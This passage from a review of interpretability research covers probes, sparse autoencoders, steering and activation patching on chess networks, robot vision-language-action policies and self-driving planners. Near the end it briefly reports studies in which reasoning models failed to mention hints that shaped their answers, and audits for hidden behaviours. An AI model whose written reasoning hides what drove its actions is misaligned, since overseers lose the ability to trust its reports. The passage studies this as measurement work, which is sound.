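An inspector may also want to report that a concept is missing, for example that a network does not encode a certain threat. This is harder to support than a positive finding because the network may encode the concept in a way the method can't read, as happened with both linear probes and sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT.

Pálsson tested probes on a network that he knew contained the information they were looking for. He trained an autoencoder to compress chess positions through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. If the reconstruction shows whether White still has a queen, the narrow layer must contain that information, since the reconstruction has no other source. The autoencoder preserved more of this information as training went on. A neural probe on the narrow layer tracked the improvement, but a linear probe and a decision-tree probe did not.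 An inspector with only the linear probe could have concluded that the network was failing to learn the concept.

Deleting a concept leads to a similar problem. Pálsson describes work on language models in which researchers removed everything a linear probe could use to detect a property, but later layers still recovered part of it. If a linear probe's accuracy drops to chance after such an edit, that shows only that the information a linear probe can detect is gone.

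How much a failed search should count depends on how often the method succeeds when the concept is there. Suppose an inspector thinks a concept is as likely to be present as absent, and the method never reports a concept that is absent. If the method detects a fraction d of the concepts that are present, the probability that the concept is present after a failed search is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

AuditBench's investigator has a success rate of 0.355 without extra tools. If d is that low, failing to find a concept lowers the probability that it is present only from 50 to 39 per cent. With the best tool, d is 0.58 and the probability falls to 30 per cent. Lowering it to about 5 per cent would require a method that detects 95 per cent of the concepts that are present. The obvious way to measure d is to plant concepts and test how many the method finds, but d could be much lower for concepts that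 arose in training.

A network's behaviour can settle some cases. If it reliably finds moves that require detecting a threat, and testers have ruled out shortcuts, then it has some way of detecting the threat, whatever the probes show. Failing to find those moves doesn't show that it can't detect the threat, since it may detect the threat and still play the wrong move.

### The choice of labels

Even with a perfect probe, an inspector has to decide what to look for. McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, which has the advantage of defining them in code. But its formula for "king safety" is only one of many possible ones, and its weights were tuned to suit Stockfish's own search.

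When Pálsson and Björnsson probed the network in Stockfish 14.1 for the terms of the engine's hand-written evaluation, material was the easiest to decode, while king safety and threats were among the hardest. As with their surrogate, king safety may have scored low partly because the network assesses it differently from a poor formula, not because the network doesn't take it into account.

A high score should also be checked against other definitions of the concept. An inspector could define king safety, for example, as the number of enemy pieces that attack squares near the king, the state of the pawns in front of it, or the danger as strong players rate it. If all of these become decodable at about the same layer and stage of training, the finding probably doesn't depend on Stockfish's formula. If only the state of the pawns does, the inspector should report that the network encodes pawn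 cover rather than king safety.

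## Do the findings carry over to policies outside board games?

In chess, an inspector who doubts Stockfish's formula for king safety can program another one. Policies for robots, cars and software agents are harder to inspect because those settings lack some of the conveniences of board games.

### What makes board games easy to inspect

Chess has a long list of named concepts that engines already compute. Driving has some ready-made concepts too. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) count a car as "close" when it is within 3 metres of another vehicle and "slow" when it moves at 1 to 2 metres a second. A robot arm's speed and height are equally easy to compute. But there is no agreed formula for whether the arm is handling a fragile object carefully, or for most of what a software assistant weighs when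 deciding which email to answer first.

A chess network receives the whole board, but a car's planner receives only what the sensors detect and the designers choose to pass on. The planner that Kenny and colleagues tested had no suitable input features for cyclists, so there may have been no representation of cyclists for a probe to find.

In chess, a search can usually establish whether a sacrifice works. A driver often has many acceptable paths, and the scoring rules for driving models trade progress against safety. An inspector can recognise a collision as a failure but can't easily tell which of two safe paths the policy should have preferred.

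Game networks also tend to be small, and experiments on them take little compute. The maze-solving network has 3.5 million weights, while the robot policies in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) have between 80 million and 7 billion. Grant and colleagues ran over 420,000 episodes, nearly all in simulators, but their tests on a real robot arm had only about 25 runs per condition.

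Even changing the input takes more work outside board games. Removing a knight from a chess position takes one edit. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed a truck from a driving scene, which required outlining it in every camera frame, filling in the background along with any shadows and reflections, and checking the results by hand.

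### Steering a robot with words

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a robot's movements. Developers usually start from a model trained on images and text, then train it further on recorded robot movements. The model has therefore been trained on text containing words like "slow" before it learns to control an arm. Finding such a concept in the robot policy shows that it remained after the second round of training, but not that it arose unaided, as concepts did in AlphaZero.

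Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used this history to find concepts without training a probe. Part of each layer in these models computes a weighted sum:

output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

The vectors w are fixed, and the amounts f depend on the input. Each vector makes some words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so a researcher can list the words it boosts most and pick out vectors associated with, for example, slowness. To steer the robot, the researcher sets the amounts for those vectors to a chosen number and leaves the other amounts unchanged. Häon and colleagues chose this method over sparse autoencoders partly because autoencoders need a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics.

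They first steered OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, on ten simulated tasks such as putting objects into containers. The arm moved 27.7 per cent further on average with the "fast" vectors active than with the "slow" ones. This comparison doesn't show which of the two edits changed the behaviour, or whether the robot completed its tasks.

A second model, π0-FAST, controlled a real arm that lifted a toy penguin into a basket. Over ten runs per condition, the "low" edit produced the lowest lifts, while the "high" edit gave much the same result as no edit. Random vectors made little difference, and adding the word "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the edit. For speed, only the "slow" edit worked, and the team tested both speed edits by computing the steered movements without running them on the arm. The researchers suggest that the unedited policy may already count as high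 and fast. Their results support the claim that the policy uses an encoding of "low", but only for one kind of pick-and-place task.

### Does the robot follow the instruction?

Grant and colleagues studied what information a robot policy acts on. The policy they describe puts a can of soup into a basket on command, but drops the soup on the floor if someone moves the basket five centimetres. As with the CoinRun agent, success in training fit two explanations. The objects were always in about the same places, so the policy could have been locating the basket or moving to memorized coordinates.

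The researchers recorded a policy's activations while it did one task. They then ran the same policy on a different scene with a different instruction, copying in the recorded activations at every time step. This is activation patching applied to a whole episode. They measured whether the resulting movements were closer to those of the recorded task or the instructed one, excluding near-ties.

| Model | Movements closer to the copied task (%) | Success at the instructed task (%) |
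|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6 | 2.6 |
| X-VLA | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4 | 5.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0 | 0.0 |
| SmolVLA | 52.1 | 0.0 |

Near-ties matter a good deal for X-VLA because they make up 60 per cent of the steps. SmolVLA's figure also doesn't show the difference between two parts of the model. Copying activations gave 78.6 per cent in the part that generates movements and 25.6 per cent in the part that processes images and language.

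A real robot arm controlled by π0.5 carried out the copied task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random edits of the same size almost never had this effect. When the researchers moved that task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the object's old position in all 50 runs.

Grant and colleagues' experiment seems too weak to support their conclusion that the policy runs a motor program tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why small changes make it fail. They copied activations into layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer module in π0.5, at every position that represents a coming movement. Copying activations so close to the output is close to replaying the recorded movements, which would end where the object used to be. Without the copied activations, the real arm went to the moved object. The late layers evidently encode coordinates,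 but the policy can compute new ones from visual input.

The tests with altered instructions are more informative. In the "object" tasks, the scene mostly determines what the robot should do, whereas in the "goal" tasks the robot needs the instruction to choose.

| Model | Object tasks, normal instruction (%) | Object tasks, no instruction (%) | Goal tasks, normal instruction (%) | Goal tasks, no instruction (%) |
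|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |

Most of these policies often succeed without an instruction when the scene is clear, but SmolVLA failed in all 500 object episodes without one. When told *not* to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet linear probes on the late layers of all five models distinguished the kinds of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy. An inspector who relied on the probes would have credited π0.5 with an understanding of "don't" that its behaviour does not show.

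The instruction can still matter. When the instruction was missing, an edit that supplied the goal at the instruction's position restored the right choice of task in four of the five models. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it.

Sparse autoencoders were less reliable. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the next 50 movements before passing them through an autoencoder. The reconstruction captured over 95 per cent of the variation, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. As with surrogates, the average error can be small even when something the policy needs is lost.

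### Cars that decide through named concepts

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished driving policy, a designer can require every decision to pass through them. Kenny and colleagues did this with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving. The original planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each one and takes the best. Their version, CW-Net, computes the scores as

score of path i = R(C(z_i))

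Here z_i is the planner's activations for the path. C turns them into values for 8 to 10 named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and R turns those values into a score. The team trained C on labelled scenes and trained the whole system to choose the same paths as the original planner.

In simulation, CW-Net's driving differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent on every measure, even though only 23 per cent of C's concept detections were correct on average. The car probably drove as well as before because the concept values carried more information than their names suggest. A value of 0.31 instead of 0.34 for "close to cyclist" can give R information about the path even if there is no cyclist.

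Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in a later study, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, which tested the CW-Net design on a simulated aircraft and a toy driving game. They swapped concept values between situations and measured how far each value moved the output while the concept's label stayed the same. If the explanations were faithful, nearly all the effect would come from concepts labelled as present. They also built their own version, CCW-Net, which shrinks the encoding of an absent concept towards zero so that it contributes nothing.

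| Task | Design | Effect carried by concepts labelled present (%) | Error in copying the expert's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | CW-Net | 50.0 | 0.122 |
| Aircraft | CCW-Net | 94.5 | 0.125 |
| Toy driving | CW-Net | 33.1 | 0.0015 |
| Toy driving | CCW-Net | 89.8 | 0.0419 |

At any time, two of the four aircraft concepts and one of the three driving concepts are present, so CW-Net's figures are what an effect spread evenly over all the concepts would produce, even though it detected them with at least 90 per cent accuracy. The more faithful design performs almost as well on the aircraft task, but its error on toy driving is 28 times as large, though both versions still got round the track. Rountree and colleagues did not retest the real car, which had a different planner and different concepts.

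High accuracy does not prevent this problem. When the researchers made 10 per cent of the aircraft labels wrong, the share carried by the present concepts fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent, but concept accuracy hardly changed.

### What the concepts revealed on the road

Kenny and colleagues also drove CW-Net on a closed course with a safety driver. At one spot the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped, which rules out the cone as the cause. To confirm that the concept caused the stops, someone would have to set its value to zero and check whether the car drives on.

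In another case, the display suggested that the car had stopped because of parked vehicles rather than a passenger pick-up zone. The car drove on once the driver had moved it further from the parked vehicles. But the team was using a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept detector only ran alongside it, so the display was a probe and had the usual weaknesses of probes.

In the most instructive test, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver grew more cautious, and a later analysis supported that caution. It showed that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that separate rule-based safety systems had stopped the car. Testing only the whole car's behaviour would have missed the fault, just as AlphaZero's search can hide a weakness in its network. The low value was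 weak evidence by itself because the detector had also failed to detect cyclists in held-out data, so the team needed the planner's chosen paths to establish what was wrong.

In an online study, 120 people watched videos of these events and rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first impression on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who saw the concept explanations averaged 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic explanation. The concept explanations helped people drop a wrong belief, but the study did not test whether they could predict what the car would do next.

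In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on a driving model instead of choosing concepts in advance. Several features that responded to a car ahead affected the model's collision scores, as they should, but also its score for obeying traffic lights, probably because cars often queue at red lights. A policy that relies on this correlation could misjudge a red light on an empty road.

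Inserting the autoencoder lowered the model's overall driving score from 0.524 to 0.496. Switching off three harmful features then raised it to 0.593. The car stayed on the road more often, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. The edit shows that the model uses these features. However, the researchers chose them for their effects on the scores, so the improvement didn't require knowing what the features mean.

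### When an agent can state its reasons

Unlike AlphaZero, an agent built on a language model can write down a reason before it acts. An inspector can read that reason, but it may leave out what drove the choice, or the action may not depend on the written text at all.

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model mentions relying on it when it influenced the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned their reliance on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), another study found three such models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study tested only hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

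Other tests remove a step from the written reasoning to check whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this with 16 models. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on medical questions. These tests all concern answers to questions, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that take a series of actions.

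Driving models that write a reason before choosing a path are a closer match. Manalu and colleagues tested four of them by changing the meaning of the written reason, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measuring how far the path moved. They subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the reason and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

In two models, AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the reason or replacing it with filler had 15.7 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras, while changing its meaning had only 3.3 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 responded most to changes in meaning, with up to 19.5 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. Manalu and colleagues call this weak, but blanking the cameras is an extreme change to compare against. The same edit moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, over half the width of a typical lane.

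The team also checked whether unedited reasons matched the paths. AutoVLA went to the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, since a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. Still, an auditor who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged one of the models, because AutoVLA's reasons describe its path well but hardly affect it, while Alpamayo-1.5's affect its path despite describing it badly.

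*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports a similar gap, with no statistical correlation across models between the quality of their language and their actions.

Inspecting activations could help explain cases like AutoVLA's. Its reason and its path may both depend on the same encoding of, for example, a blocked lane. A researcher could test this by editing that encoding and checking whether the text and the path change together, which editing the text alone cannot show. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) translates a language model's activations into words at each step of its written reasoning, then trains a classifier on features of these translations to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translations need the same checks as any other decoding method. In the AuditBench tests for hidden behaviours, tools that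 read activations helped less than well-chosen prompts.

### Which results from games have been repeated?

In robot and driving policies, as in game-playing ones, researchers have decoded concepts, changed behaviour by editing activations, and found decodable information that the policy often ignores. But no edit in the robot and driving experiments above was nearly as precise as those on Othello-GPT, where changing one disc produced almost exactly the predicted set of legal moves. This is partly because robots and cars have no list of correct movements to compare with.

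None of these robot and driving studies followed concepts through training from a random start, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. Häon and colleagues came closest. They compared a robot policy with the vision-language model it came from and found readable vectors at similar rates in both.

The same studies did not test for look-ahead of the kind found in Leela either. Such a test would need a different design, because many of these policies output a whole series of movements or a path several seconds long, so the future moves are already part of the output. For a driving policy, it would be better to test whether it represents how another driver will respond to its path, and whether that changes the path it chooses.

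They also did not try to extract new concepts and teach them to experts, as Schut and colleagues did. Unlike AlphaZero, the planner that Kenny and colleagues used and most of these robot policies learned by imitating people, so there may be fewer new concepts to find in them.
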